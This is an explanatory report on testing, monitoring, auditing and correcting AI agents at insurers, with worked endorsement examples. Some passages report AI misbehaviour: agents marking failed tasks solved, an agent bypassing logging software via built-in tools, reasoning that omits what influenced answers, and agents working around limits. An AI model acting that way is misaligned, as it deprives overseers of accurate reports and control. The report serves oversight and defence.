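Planted errors test reviewers only on the kinds of mistake that someone thought to plant. A blind second review can reveal other kinds, because another person decides a real case from the original documents without seeing the agent's recommendation or the first reviewer's decision. If each insurer did this for 200 approved recommendations, and the second reviewers were always right, they would find about 16 errors at the insurer with inattentive reviewers and probably none or one at the other.

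This second review takes more time than planting errors. At six minutes each, 200 cases take 20 hours, and usually longer because the second reviewer has no summary to start from. Second reviewers also make mistakes, and two good adjusters can value the same damaged roof differently, so a third person should look at the disagreements before the insurer counts them as errors.

An insurer that can't afford to run both tests routinely could plant errors every week and reserve blind reviews for refusals and fraud accusations, where a missed error does the most harm.

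### Using a second model as a critic

Having a second AI model check the agent's work first can also reduce the burden on reviewers. *Agentic AI for Commercial Insurance Underwriting with Adversarial Self-Critique* (Roy and Singh, 2026) tested this on 500 applications for business insurance in November and December 2025. An agent read each application and the insurer's guidelines, then recommended accepting it, declining it or referring it to a person. A critic, told to act as a sceptical internal reviewer, compared every stated fact with the documents and listed the problems it found. The agent revised its recommendation once before a human underwriter saw it. Neither the agent nor the critic could accept an application on its own.

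| | Agent alone | Agent with critic |
|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendations | 92% | 96% |
| Cases with unsupported claims | 11.3% | 3.8% |
| Risks wrongly accepted | 18 | 5 |
| Contradictory files noticed, out of 30 | 13 | 27 |
| Median processing time | 15 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Model cost per case | $0.29 | $0.55 |

A restaurant stated on its application that it served no alcohol, but the attached menu listed a full bar. Without the critic, the agent recommended standard terms. After the critic flagged the menu, the agent made its recommendation conditional on resolving the contradiction. The critic helped most with complex applications, where accuracy rose from 85% to 93%, compared with a rise from 98% to 99% for simple ones.

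The results are promising, because an extra 26 cents is very little to pay for avoiding a bad commercial risk, but they have several limits. First, the experiment can't show whether underwriters make fewer mistakes with this system than without it. The study used experts' decisions as the correct answers, so it lists manual underwriting as 100% accurate, although elsewhere it gives a human benchmark of 98% for complex cases.

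The error counts are also hard to reconcile. Accuracy of 96% means that 20 of 500 recommendations were wrong. Roy and Singh report five wrongly accepted risks and a false-negative rate of 1%, which is another five, so these account for only ten of the 20 errors. For the agent alone, the same calculation accounts for 28 of 40. The missing errors may be recommendations with unnecessary conditions, because Roy and Singh separately estimate that about 3% of cases, or 15, were too cautious. Adding those 15 to the five wrongly accepted risks would give 20, but they do not show this calculation.

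The agent and the critic both used Claude Sonnet 4.5, so they may share blind spots. In one case, neither fully recognised that a daycare on the premises triggered a special rule. Roy and Singh describe their results as an upper bound on real performance because they used curated cases and one insurer's guidelines. They also tested only 15 attacks using hidden instructions. None succeeded, but that would be plausible even if such attacks worked one time in ten.

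A critic alone would not solve the staffing problem. It raised at least one issue in 45% of cases, and about one in eight of its flags was a false alarm. If the insurer with 10,000 actions a day sent every flagged case to a person, it would need 450 hours of review instead of 50. Letting the agent fix what the critic finds and escalating only the serious problems that remain would take less staff time, but the insurer would have to trust the two models to settle the rest.

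The accuracy figures measure what the system recommended, not what underwriters decided after reading it. Roy and Singh warn that underwriters may rely on the system too much, and suggest regular audits that compare how often they accept recommendations with how often the recommendations are right. A more accurate agent could make underwriters rely on it even more. Suppose the agent alone makes 40 errors and underwriters catch 75% of them, so ten get through. Adding the critic cuts the errors to 20, but if underwriters become less careful and catch only half, ten still get through. An insurer that adds a critic should plant errors before and after the change to check whether its reviewers still catch as many of them.

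## Testing an agent before release and watching it afterwards

Reviewers miss some errors and never see most of an agent's routine actions, so an insurer needs to know how often the agent is wrong before letting it touch a real policy. It is sensible to test the agent on past cases first, then add simulated customers and faulty tools, then run it on live cases without letting its actions take effect, and then give it a few real customers. Most errors should appear in the early stages, where they harm nobody. Monitoring continues for as long as the agent runs. Benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) provide evidence about the simulated stages, but the advice on live cases rests on reasoning and invented examples.

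### Replaying past cases

An insurer can test an agent on, say, 500 policy changes that its clerks made last year. For each one, it sets up a separate copy of its systems with the customer's records as they stood when the request arrived. It then gives the agent the customer's original email and compares the outcome with the correct one. The agent must not have access to later notes, because they could reveal the clerk's decision.

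The clerk's decision may also have been wrong. ASIC found pricing errors that insurers had missed for years, and an agent that repeated such an error would pass a test based on old records. An experienced person should confirm the correct answer for each case before the insurer tests the agent on it.

A test has to check the whole database, including the fields that should have stayed the same. In the method described in *Agent-Diff* (2026), each task starts in a fresh environment, and the software takes a snapshot of every table before and after the agent's run. Without such a comparison, a test can miss extra changes. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) reports that its automatic checks could not detect duplicates, so an agent that created two records when the task required one could still pass. An insurer using similar checks might miss a duplicate policy.

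The software that grades the agent can also be wrong. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) describes a benchmark that replayed the correct solution in the test database and never restored the agent's version. This did not affect the benchmark's own software, but researchers who graded the runs in a separate step were checking the correct solution instead of the agent's work, so an agent that changed nothing and said goodbye passed. An insurer can catch this fault by testing a dummy agent that does nothing and another that makes a known mistake, and confirming that both fail.

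Replay cannot show how an agent handles a conversation that never took place. If the agent reads "take my son off the car until June" and sensibly asks for the exact date, last year's file contains no reply from the customer. Replay also leaves out new products and new kinds of request.

### Simulated customers and faulty tools

A second language model can play the customer, responding to what the agent has just written instead of following a fixed script. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a set of 555 tasks in nine areas of business, works this way.

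UNDERWRITE, a benchmark from early 2026, applies the idea to business insurance. It has 300 tasks, such as deciding whether a company qualifies as a small business, and insurance experts helped write the rules of its fictional insurer. The agent searches databases and questions a simulated underwriter. The 13 models tested got from about 30% to about 90% of the tasks right. Some recommended common industry products that this insurer did not sell. Claude Haiku 4.5 got almost every task right when the answer was predictable, but only 66% when the insurer's own rules made the answer most surprising. A general test of insurance knowledge would therefore overstate how well an agent applies a particular company's rules.

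UNDERWRITE tested models from 2025 and gave them read-only tools, so an agent could give bad advice but couldn't damage a record. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on tasks that change records. Its 507 tasks include 100 at a fictional car insurer, where the agent might add a driver, extend a payment deadline, open a claim or cancel a policy. The agent has 14 tools that change records and 19 that only read them. To pass, it must leave the database in exactly the required state.

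Claude Opus 5 had the best result on the car insurance tasks, at 65.8%. The average across 14 models was about 33%, compared with 59% for retail, and was the lowest of the five business areas in the study.

In one failed run, a customer is a week late with a $210 payment and asks for more time. The insurer allows customers of her type two extensions in 12 months. The agent looks up her history, finds that she has already had two, and grants a third. Every tool works, and the agent gives her a new due date and marks the request as solved. The mistake shows up only when the resulting database is compared with the correct one.

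Failed runs commonly ended normally in all five areas. Li and colleagues examined 79,853 failed runs by 12 models. In 81% of them, the agent had used a tool that changes records and then finished normally. In 67%, the last tool response also contained no explicit error. An insurer that measures success by completed tasks would therefore count many failures as successes.

The scores don't show how often a well-prepared agent would fail at a real insurer. The records were synthetic, and the researchers capped the length of each model response. The simulated customers were easier than real ones, because they stayed cooperative and were not designed to misremember facts or change their minds. The researchers also graded the insurance tasks only on the database, so an agent could make the right change, tell the customer something false, such as that the policy covers pizza deliveries, and still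 pass.

An insurer should therefore add difficult simulated customers of its own. One could give the wrong policy number, and another could change her mind after the agent has updated the record. A person should read a sample of the conversations to check what the agent promised and whether the simulated customer behaved as intended. A health insurer needs a larger simulation with several roles. *CHI-Bench* (2026) includes requests for treatment that pass through nurse and physician reviewers before the insurer decides.

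#### Breaking the tools on purpose

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures how well an agent copes with faults by dividing its accuracy with faults by its accuracy without them. An agent that gets 90% of tasks right normally and 72% when tools time out or return errors scores 0.8. The paper applies the same ratio to reworded requests, such as "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription", and to harmless changes in the data, such as a new date format.

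One study tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that large recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. Its overall reliability score excludes safety, because an average can hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1%.

One of the most useful faults for an insurer to simulate is a lost reply to a refund request, which can lead the agent to issue the refund twice. The agent passes if it checks whether the refund went through before trying again. But the insurer can only simulate faults that somebody has thought of, and its test systems will probably be tidier than the real ones.

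### When one success isn't enough

An agent can succeed at a task once and fail at the same task an hour later. Researchers measure this consistency with pass^k, the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed. If the attempts are independent and each has the same chance of success, p, then pass^k is pᵏ. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time would succeed eight times in a row only about 43% of the time (0.9⁸).

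A similar-looking measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For the same agent, it is almost 100% with eight attempts. Pass@k is useful for a programmer who can try eight solutions and keep one that works, but an insurer's agent has to get a refund right the first time.

The pass^k score also shows whether failures are spread across all tasks or concentrated in a few. Suppose two agents each succeed 90% of the time on 100 tasks. One has a 90% chance on every task, so its pass^8 is 43%. The other always succeeds on 90 tasks and always fails on ten, so its pass^8 is still 90%. If an agent's score falls less as k rises than it would with the same chance of success on every task, its failures are probably concentrated in certain tasks.

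In UNDERWRITE, correctness fell by roughly 20% when an agent had to succeed four times in a row. If a model starts at 90%, that fall leaves it at 70% or slightly higher, whereas failures spread evenly across tasks would bring it down to 66%. The difference suggests that failures cluster a little on particular tasks. Li and colleagues ran each of their 507 tasks 20 times, and their results show much more clustering in some models.

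| Model | Average success | Tasks passed all 20 times | Tasks failed all 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 31 |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have nearly the same average pass rate, but GPT-6 Astra gave the same result all 20 times on 378 tasks, while Kimi-K3 did so on only 99. If GPT-6 Astra had a 58.3% chance of passing each task on every attempt, it would almost certainly not have passed any task all 20 times.

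An insurer could reasonably prefer the more predictable model, because it can give the agent the kinds of task the agent always gets right and leave the rest to people. This works only if the insurer can tell which kind each request is when it arrives. If it can't, clustered failures are dangerous, because an agent that always mishandles students who leave for university will get every such family's policy wrong.

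### Shadow running

In shadow running, the agent receives real cases as they arrive, but its actions don't take effect. Clerks handle the same cases as usual without seeing what the agent proposed, since that could influence their decisions. The insurer then compares the agent's proposals with the clerks' decisions.

Suppose the agent and the clerks agree on 1,900 of 2,000 policy changes. A third person reviews the other 100 and finds that the agent was wrong in 60, the clerk was wrong in 30, and either answer was acceptable in 10. The agent's error rate is then at least 3%, and the clerks' is at least 1.5%. Both could still be wrong in some of the cases where they agreed, so the third person should check a sample of those too.

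Shadow running includes the misspelled names, blurred scans and odd requests that a simulation tends to leave out. But the agent can't email the customer, so the insurer never learns how the customer would have reacted to the email. Tasks with several steps are also hard to test. If the agent removes a driver and then reads the record to check, the driver will still be there, because the removal had no effect. The agent might then try again or report a fault that doesn't exist. The insurer can avoid this by having the agent change a temporary copy of the customer's record.

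The period may also be too short to include rare events. Results from two quiet weeks in May are weak evidence of how the agent will handle the week after a storm.

### Limited release and what a clean sample proves

After shadow running, the insurer can let the agent act on a small share of real cases with low caps, much as it would release a price change to a few customers first. The insurer should choose the cases at random within each type of action, because if managers pick simple policies or patient customers, the results will overstate how well the agent performs.

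Suppose the agent takes 100 actions a day and staff check every one. After three days, they have checked 300 actions and found no errors. The insurer can be 95% confident only that the true error rate is below about 1%, because an agent with a 1% error rate has about a 5% chance of getting 300 random cases right. If the agent later handles 10,000 actions a day, it could still make up to about 100 errors a day.

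If none of the checked cases has an error, dividing three by the number of cases gives a quick estimate of this upper limit. Showing that the error rate is below 0.1% would therefore take about 3,000 cases without an error, or 300 hours of checking at six minutes each.

The 1% figure is too low if the checkers miss errors. If they catch only three-quarters of them, finding no errors in a sample of 300 is consistent with a true error rate of up to about 1.3%. The rule also assumes 300 different cases drawn at random. Running 30 cases ten times each produces 300 results, but if failures are concentrated in certain cases, those results are weak evidence about cases outside the 30.

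A random sample of an agent's actions may contain very few of the ones that matter most. If one action in 100 is a refund, 300 random actions will include about three refunds, and three correct refunds are very little evidence that the agent handles refunds reliably. At 100 actions a day, the insurer would wait 300 days to see 300 refunds. The insurer could include a larger share of refunds in the release, or have a person approve each refund until the agent has handled enough of them.

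A limited release can also miss harm that appears late. For example, a thief needs time to learn that an agent pays small claims without approval. Staff should therefore check the policy records instead of waiting for complaints.

### Changes that should trigger a new test

A good test result applies to the system that the insurer tested, and the system can change the next day. Imsirovic of AM Best told regulators that insurers should decide in advance which changes lead to another review, according to the minutes that NAIC published. For an agent, the list should include at least these:

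- **The model.** A newer model may be worse at a particular job. On the car insurance tasks of Li and colleagues, GPT-5.4 succeeded 62.7% of the time, but the later GPT-6 Astra managed only 46.6%.
- **The instructions.** *GDPevo* (2026) tested one model on health insurance work such as authorisations and appeals. Its score rose from 51% to between 68% and 71% when it received written guidance drawn from earlier tasks. If better guidance can help that much, a careless edit could plausibly do similar damage.
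- **The tools.** If the tool for removing drivers gains a field for an end date, the agent has to learn to fill it in. The same applies when the insurer adds a new component, such as the critic that Roy and Singh tested.
- **The permissions.** Raising a payment cap from £500 to £2,000 exposes the agent to larger and often more complicated claims.
- **The computing budget.** The UK AI Security Institute's cyberattack tests, which Imsirovic cited, showed that a larger budget alone can make the same model more capable. An insurance agent with more attempts might solve more cases, but it might also find more ways around a limit.
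- **The product rules.** When an exclusion changes, the agent may keep applying the old wording from a stored document or an earlier case.

How much the insurer retests can depend on the change. A new model needs the whole test sequence again, including shadow running, while a new field in one tool might need only the tasks that use it and a fixed set of common tasks. The insurer should also keep some test cases secret from the people who write the agent's instructions, because anyone who knows the cases could improve the score by tuning the instructions to them. Version 5.0 of the NAIC's draft supplement includes a question about whether the people who test a system are independent of those who developed it.

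Comparing average scores before and after a change can hide what went wrong. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) instead compares results task by task. Suppose an insurer runs 200 tasks several times each, before and after it edits the agent's instructions. After the edit, 15 tasks that used to succeed every time no longer do, and three that used to fail at least once now succeed every time. The share of tasks that always succeed has fallen by only six percentage points. But if the edit had made no difference, a split this uneven would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The insurer should review those 15 tasks, especially if most of them involve one group of customers, such as young drivers.

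A vendor may also change the model without telling anyone. The insurer can run the same 50 test tasks every morning and investigate if the results suddenly change. Fifty tasks are too few to detect a small decline, but they could reveal a large one before the day's work begins.

### Monitoring that leads to action

The agent's work can change even if nobody changes the agent. For example, a storm can bring unfamiliar claims, and a new advertisement can bring customers with different questions. To catch such shifts, the insurer needs a set of measures, each with a threshold, an action and a named person responsible for it. The table gives a starting set.

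| Measure | What a change may mean | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in a random sample | The agent is getting worse, or the cases are getting harder | Require approval for that type of action until staff find the cause |
| Removals, cancellations or payments per hour | Many errors with one cause | Have the software pause the agent at once |
| Share of cases the agent escalates | A fall may mean that it now guesses in doubtful cases | Check extra cases that it did not escalate |
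| Override rate | The agent has changed, or the reviewers have | Plant errors to find out which |
| Tool errors and repeated attempts | A connected system is failing | Stop changes to that system and look for duplicates |
| Actions that the software's limits blocked | A bad instruction, or an agent working around a limit | Read the cases before restoring or widening any permission |
| Complaints and corrections by customer group | The agent treats one group wrongly | Check past actions for the whole group |
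| Results of the morning test | The vendor may have changed the model | Return the agent to shadow running |

If an alarm threshold is too sensitive, it will cause so many false alarms that staff start to ignore them. Suppose an insurer accepts an error rate of 0.5% and checks 100 random actions a day. Over three days, it would expect one or two errors in 300 actions. An alarm that goes off at five errors will give a false alarm about twice a year. If the true error rate rises to 3%, the alarm has about a 94% chance of going off within the first three days.

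Three days is too slow for a fault that affects thousands of policies in one night. The hourly counts should therefore trigger an automatic pause, while a person can decide how to respond to a slow rise in errors or complaints. A false pause delays some customers for an hour or two, which is usually acceptable when a pause could stop 3,200 wrong removals. That delay would be too long for a family waiting for hotel money after a flood, so staff need to be ready to take over urgent cases whenever the agent stops.

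## Keeping an audit trail and correcting errors

When an alarm goes off, staff can pause the agent within minutes, but they still have to find out what it did and which policies it affected. They need an audit trail to do this. An audit trail is a record from which someone else can reconstruct what the agent saw, what it did and what it was allowed to do.

Suppose the driver who asked the insurer to take her son off her car policy until June had a policy that began on 1 September, and she sent the email at the end of January. The agent removed him permanently and credited her $25 a month for the remaining seven months, or $175. The son came home and crashed in the second week of June, and the insurer refused the $2,500 claim because he wasn't on the policy. She complained, and an investigator had to work out what had happened more than four months earlier.

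### The record of one endorsement

A good record of that change would contain the following fields.

| Field | What it contains here | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Her email, word for word | What did the customer ask for? |
| Customer identity | Her address on file and the code she entered | Was it really her? |
| Agent and model version | The endorsement agent and its exact model | Which system acted? |
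| Instructions | The version in force that night | What had the insurer told the agent to do? |
| Data retrieved | Her policy and its list of drivers | What information did the agent have? |
| Tool calls and replies | "Remove driver", from 1 February; reply "success" | What did the agent do, and what came back? |
| Permission used | The agent's own login, which may propose removals | Did it have the right to do this? |
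| Rule applied | Removals need a person's approval | Which limit did the software check? |
| Human approval | The reviewer's name, the time and the text on her screen | Who agreed, and to what? |
| State before | Son on the policy, $1,500 a year | What should the insurer restore? |
| State after | Son gone, $1,200 a year, $175 credit | What changed? |

Comparing the fields shows that the fault is in the tool. The email mentions June, but the tool call has no end date because the tool accepts only a name and a start date. Every customer who asked for a temporary removal could have the same problem. If the tool had accepted an end date and the agent had left it blank, the investigator would look at the model and its instructions instead. The reviewer saw only "remove driver at customer's request", so telling her to be more careful would achieve little.

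A version number is useful only if the insurer has kept that version. If staff overwrite the agent's instructions or the policy wording it retrieves each time they edit them, nobody can check in June what the agent was working from in January. Regulators using version 5.0 of the NAIC's draft supplement would ask insurers for the name and version number of each high-risk model. An insurer that rents its agent may need a contract term to get the version from the vendor.

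Keeping a transcript of everything the agent read and wrote is easier than filling in separate fields, but a transcript is a poor substitute. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) compared the two on simulated incidents. Searching the structured fields for events involving a guardrail (a software check on the agent's actions) returned only relevant results, while just 1.3% of the results from a plain text search were relevant. An investigator could use a transcript to look into one complaint, but would need structured fields to find every similar case among thousands.

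### Why the agent's explanation isn't proof

The investigator could also ask the agent why it removed the son, or read the reasoning it wrote at the time. It might have written, "The customer no longer wants her son on the policy." A language model produces explanations the same way it produces any other text, and even a plausible one is not guaranteed to match what caused the action.

Experiments have found that models' written reasoning often leaves out what influenced their answers. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) showed models example questions whose correct answer was always "A". The models then chose "A" more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and their written reasoning justified the answer without mentioning the pattern. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) tested models that write out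 long reasoning before they answer. Each question included a hint. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%.

These models are now well out of date, and current ones may give different percentages. Written reasoning also appears to be more informative on hard problems. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) found that models struggled to hide what they were doing when they couldn't complete a task without writing out the steps. Removing a driver is an easy task, though, so an insurer can't count on the written reasoning to be as informative there.

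An inaccurate explanation is most dangerous when it leaves out a cause the insurer would not want to find. An agent might recommend a fraud investigation partly because of a customer's postcode, but write only that she reported the accident late. The insurer can test this by changing only the postcode in a copy of the file and running each version 20 times. If the agent recommends an investigation 14 times with the city postcode and three times with the suburban one, the postcode affects its recommendation, even though the explanation didn't mention it.

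Bindschaedler and colleagues leave the model's written reasoning out of their log. They argue that it varies between models and versions, raises privacy problems, and may be covered by a supplier's ban on recording it. An insurer that is allowed to keep the reasoning could store it separately for a few weeks, since it can suggest where to look when investigating an error, but shouldn't copy it into letters to customers. EIOPA expects insurers to explain, on request and in plain language, how an AI system influenced a decision that materially affects the customer. The data the agent retrieved and the rule the software applied are a more reliable basis for that explanation.

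### Tamper-evident logs

After a costly error, someone may want to change the record, for instance by adding an approval that nobody gave. A tamper-evident log makes such changes visible. Software calculates a digest of each entry, a short code that changes completely if anyone alters a single letter. Each new entry also contains the previous entry's digest.

Suppose entry 2 records that nobody approved a removal, and someone edits it to include an approval. Its digest no longer matches the copy in entry 3. To hide the edit, they would have to update entry 3 and every entry after it.

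A person who controls the whole log can rewrite all of it. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026), a design for software that checks an agent's actions, acknowledges that nobody could detect a complete rewrite unless the latest digest also existed somewhere else. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) similarly notes that when a company runs its own log, outsiders still have to trust the company. The insurer can solve this by regularly sending the latest digest to an auditor, a timestamping service or a public blockchain.

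The overhead is small. In tests by Bindschaedler and colleagues, their full system added about 48 millionths of a second and 512 bytes per event, and recording digests on a blockchain cost $2.30 per 100,000 events. An agent that takes 10,000 actions a day, each producing ten events, would add about five seconds of computing, 51 megabytes and $2.30 a day, plus storage for the documents themselves. The system detected every edit, deletion and reordering that the researchers tried.

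Most insurers don't need the blockchain. The same researchers think a chained log on storage that nobody can overwrite is enough for internal audits, and a timestamping service may be cheaper where both sides already accept the same auditor. A public chain makes more sense for disputes between companies that never agreed on a neutral party. An insurer and its vendor can avoid this by naming a neutral party in their contract.

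An intact chain shows that nobody has changed the entries since the insurer fixed their digests, but not that the entries were true when written. If the policy system replied "success" but failed to save the change, the log preserves that false reply. If an attacker takes over the computer that writes the log, every later entry could be false.

It also doesn't show that the log is complete. Kodathala tested two agent systems whose built-in tools were still switched on alongside the checking software. The model used the built-in tools for the sensitive action and bypassed the software that kept the log, so the action wasn't logged. An insurer can look for such gaps by comparing the log with the policy system's own history each night. If the policy system shows 9,412 changes under the agent's login and the log contains 9,400, someone has to explain the 12 missing entries.

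### Designs and standards for agent logs

Several designs from 2026 use chained logs. They were built for different problems, and an insurer might borrow something from each. One of them, Chen's budget system, also keeps separate logs for debugging, contract disputes and estimating future losses. These three logs share event numbers, so staff can join them when necessary and delete them at different times.

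| Design | Useful feature | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Bindschaedler and colleagues | Records which agent asked another to act, and with what authority | Tested on synthetic work and coding tasks |
| Kodathala | Ties each tool call to a verified message from a user | Misses actions that bypass the software |
| Chen | Keeps a digest of exactly what each action changed | Full replay test not yet built |
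| *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* | Covers approvals and messages between agents while keeping sensitive files private | Shows only whether a selected record has changed |

In Kodathala's design, each user has a secret key that signs her messages, and the agent must cite the latest verified message whenever it calls a tool. This is particularly important in policy administration because the agent's login shows that the agent had permission to propose removals, but not that this customer asked for one. Customers won't manage secret keys themselves, but the insurer's app could do it for them.

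Chen's design would help an investigator check the software's decision. The software should always reach the same result given the same proposal, records and rules. The investigator can replay an action to see whether the software should have allowed it, even if the language model would propose something different the second time.

There is no settled standard for AI agent logs yet. The Internet Engineering Task Force has a draft format for chained agent logs, but according to Bindschaedler and colleagues, it includes no evaluation and no way to disclose single entries while hiding the rest. ISO and IEC have also been drafting a standard on AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970. Until a standard is settled, an insurer should at least be able to export its logs in a form that another company's software can read. Otherwise, it could lose access to its own past logs when it changes vendor.

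### How long insurers must keep records

The EIOPA Opinion of 6 August 2025 relies on an existing EU rule that insurers keep "adequate and orderly records" of their business. For AI systems, EIOPA expects insurers to record the training data, the test data and the modelling methods, so that others can trace and reproduce the results. An annex gives examples of what to record for higher-risk uses, such as the reasons for using AI, the staff involved, the choice of algorithm and how the insurer measures performance. EIOPA took these examples from a 2021 report by its stakeholder group and does not treat them as mandatory.

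The annex gives examples of records about how people built a model. None of them records an individual action, so an insurer could keep them all and still be unable to show who removed the son. Insurers that use agents need both kinds of record. In August 2027, two years after publishing the Opinion, EIOPA plans to look at how national supervisors apply it.

The AI Act is more specific about logs, but only for high-risk systems, which in insurance are mainly those used for life and health pricing. Article 12 requires these systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws require otherwise. Financial institutions must keep these logs as part of the records required by financial services law. Article 18 also requires providers to keep the technical documentation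 for ten years. These duties apply from 2 December 2027.

Six months of logs would not be enough to trace many insurance errors. If the son had crashed in August instead of June, a log from January would have been deleted by then. Some of the breaches in ASIC's Australian data went unnoticed for more than five years, and a life insurance error may be discovered only after a death. A sensible minimum is the period in which a customer could still bring a legal claim over the change. In England and Wales, for example, that is usually six years for a breach of contract.

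US examiners also have a use for these records. Many states already require claim files detailed enough to reconstruct what happened and when. PYMNTS reports that regulators working on the supplement are looking at change histories and at whether a company can audit and explain an AI-generated outcome.

### Deletion rights and the agent's memory

A log that keeps every email for six years will contain medical details, bank accounts and family disputes. The GDPR requires companies to keep personal data no longer than necessary and gives people a right to have it erased. Exceptions include data a company needs to meet a legal obligation or defend a legal claim, so an insurer can usually refuse to erase the record of a recent endorsement, but it can't use these exceptions to keep everything forever.

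Erasing an entry from a chained log would break the chain. To avoid this, Kodathala designed a system that encrypts the content of each entry and, when someone has a right to erasure, clears the encrypted content but leaves the entry and its digest in place. According to Kodathala, anyone can still verify the chain afterwards, but nobody can read what the customer wrote. A data protection authority could still ask whether the remaining digest identifies a person, which it might if the original content was easy to guess. Someone could calculate the digests of all possible phone numbers and look for a match, so the insurer should mix a random secret into the content before calculating the digest, and delete the secret when it clears the content.

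Encryption can also limit what an auditor sees. In the design by Bindschaedler and colleagues, each entry has its own key, so an auditor investigating three events out of a thousand gets only three keys. A court could override this protection by ordering the insurer to hand over the key from which the software derives all the keys for a batch.

Some agents keep notes from one task to the next. According to the NAIC's minutes, Imsirovic of AM Best told regulators that insurers need to know what data such a system keeps, for how long, and whether they can correct or delete that data when a policyholder asks. He said this is difficult because the data now sits inside the system instead of beside it.

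If the insurer puts the son back on the policy but leaves "son no longer drives the car" in the agent's notes, the agent could remove him again at renewal. The insurer therefore has to correct the notes whenever it corrects the policy. This is manageable if the insurer stores each note as an ordinary record with the policy number, source and expiry date. It is much harder if the agent blends notes about many customers into one summary, or if the vendor has used the conversations to train a model, because no one can reliably remove a single customer's data from a trained model. An agent that handles endorsements can usually work without memory by reading the policy afresh each time.

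### Finding and correcting every affected policy

The investigator now knows that the tool can't record a temporary removal. The insurer should first withdraw the agent's permission to propose removals, but it can leave the other permissions in place if the log shows no fault in them. Before anyone corrects a policy, staff should save a copy of the log and the affected records, since corrections could destroy evidence of how far the error spread.

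The search for affected customers is called a look-back. Under ASIC's guidance on compensating customers, firms should begin it from the date on which they reasonably suspect the failure first caused a loss. Here, that is the day the tool went live, not the day the driver complained. Suppose the agent has removed 30 drivers a night for the 200 nights the tool has been in use, or 6,000 in all. Staff search the original requests and find 240 that mention a return date.

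That search will miss some people, such as a customer who wrote "while he's away this term" without giving a date. Staff could check a random 300 of the other 5,760 removals, but even if they found no errors, up to about 1% of the group, or 58 customers, could still have the wrong cover. It would be safer to write to all 6,000 customers, name the removed driver and ask whether the removal should be permanent. The insurer should also check whether clerks or other agents used the same tool.

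For errors like this one, the insurer should add a correcting entry to each policy and leave the wrong entry visible in the history, as an accountant does. Rolling the whole database back to the day before the tool went live would also fix the 240 policies, but it would erase more than six months of payments, new addresses and genuine claims. In the driver's case, the correcting entry puts her son back on the policy from 1 June. She was due a credit of $100 for the four months from February to May and received $175, so in principle she owes $75. The insurer could reasonably waive this because it made the mistake.

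Software can use the before and after states to do much of this work. It can correct a policy that hasn't changed since the error, but a person should decide what to do if something has changed, for instance because the family has sold the car. The insurer also has to check its other systems for effects of the error, which may include a refusal letter, a reserve of zero and a renewal quote without the son. It should test the corrections on a copy first, because a mistake in a hurried repair could affect all 240 policies.

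In this example, 150 of the 240 drivers have a return date that is still in the future, so adding the date now prevents any harm. Another 87 have already been driving without cover but have had no accident, and the remaining three have crashed.

### What a correction can't undo

Chen classifies actions partly by whether the system can restore the earlier state, a distinction that is also useful after an error. Overwriting a record is reversible if someone can still recover the old value, but deleting a whole table is not. Actions that commit the company to an outsider have their own category, which takes priority over the others, because the software can't undo them by itself.

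| Effect of the error | Can the insurer reverse it? | What it can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Son missing from the policy | Yes | Add him back from the right date |
| Wrong credit | Yes | Correct the bill or waive the difference |
| Accident during the gap in cover | No | Pay the claim as if he had been covered |
| Fine for driving without insurance | Not by itself | Confirm the error to the court or police |
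| Months without a car | No | Pay for a replacement car and other losses |
| Fraud accusation sent to other insurers | Only its own copy | Tell every recipient and give the customer a letter |

ASIC's guidance aims to return customers as nearly as possible to the position they would have been in without the failure. Paying the driver the $2,500 late may not achieve that. If she spent $600 on a hire car while she waited, she is still worse off, so the insurer should ask about such costs instead of waiting for her to work out that she can claim them.

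Restoring cover for the 87 drivers who had no accident costs the insurer little, but the gap matters to them. One may have been fined, another may have bought a second policy, and some may have avoided harm only by luck. The insurer should tell them about the gap even though it has closed it.

A false accusation that an insurer has shared with other companies is the hardest effect of an error to repair. Article 19 of the GDPR requires a company that corrects or erases someone's data to tell everyone it sent the data to, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. The insurer can do that only if its log lists the recipients. Even then, a second insurer may already have refused the customer, and she may have truthfully reported that refusal to a third. Insurers therefore have a strong reason to spend more on checking an accusation before they make it than on any system for withdrawing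 it.

### Telling people and keeping the work going

In its letter, the insurer should tell customers what was wrong, between which dates, what it has done about it, and what they need to do. A letter containing only "We have updated your policy" would leave the driver unaware that her son had no cover for two weeks. Customers also need a way to object. EIOPA expects insurers to provide a means of redress for people harmed by an AI system, and considers an ordinary complaints procedure normally enough.

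The type of error determines whether the insurer has to tell a regulator. Under the GDPR, a company generally has 72 hours to report a personal data breach, which would usually include sending one customer's details to another. Under DORA, an insurer must report a major IT incident within four hours of classifying it as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. A few hundred wrong endorsements might not count as either a personal data breach or a major IT incident.

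US insurers face a similar gap. Many states have laws on reporting cybersecurity events, but they mainly concern unauthorised access, which did not occur when the agent removed the son. Mondaq (2026) reports that the NAIC is planning a portal where an insurer could send one notice to several states and update it during an investigation. The portal is not yet running, and regulators asked for another security review after a recent cybersecurity incident at the NAIC. An insurer should decide in advance which agent errors it will report voluntarily, because a regulator who first learns of 240 uncovered drivers from a newspaper will probably ask whether there are other errors the insurer hasn't reported.

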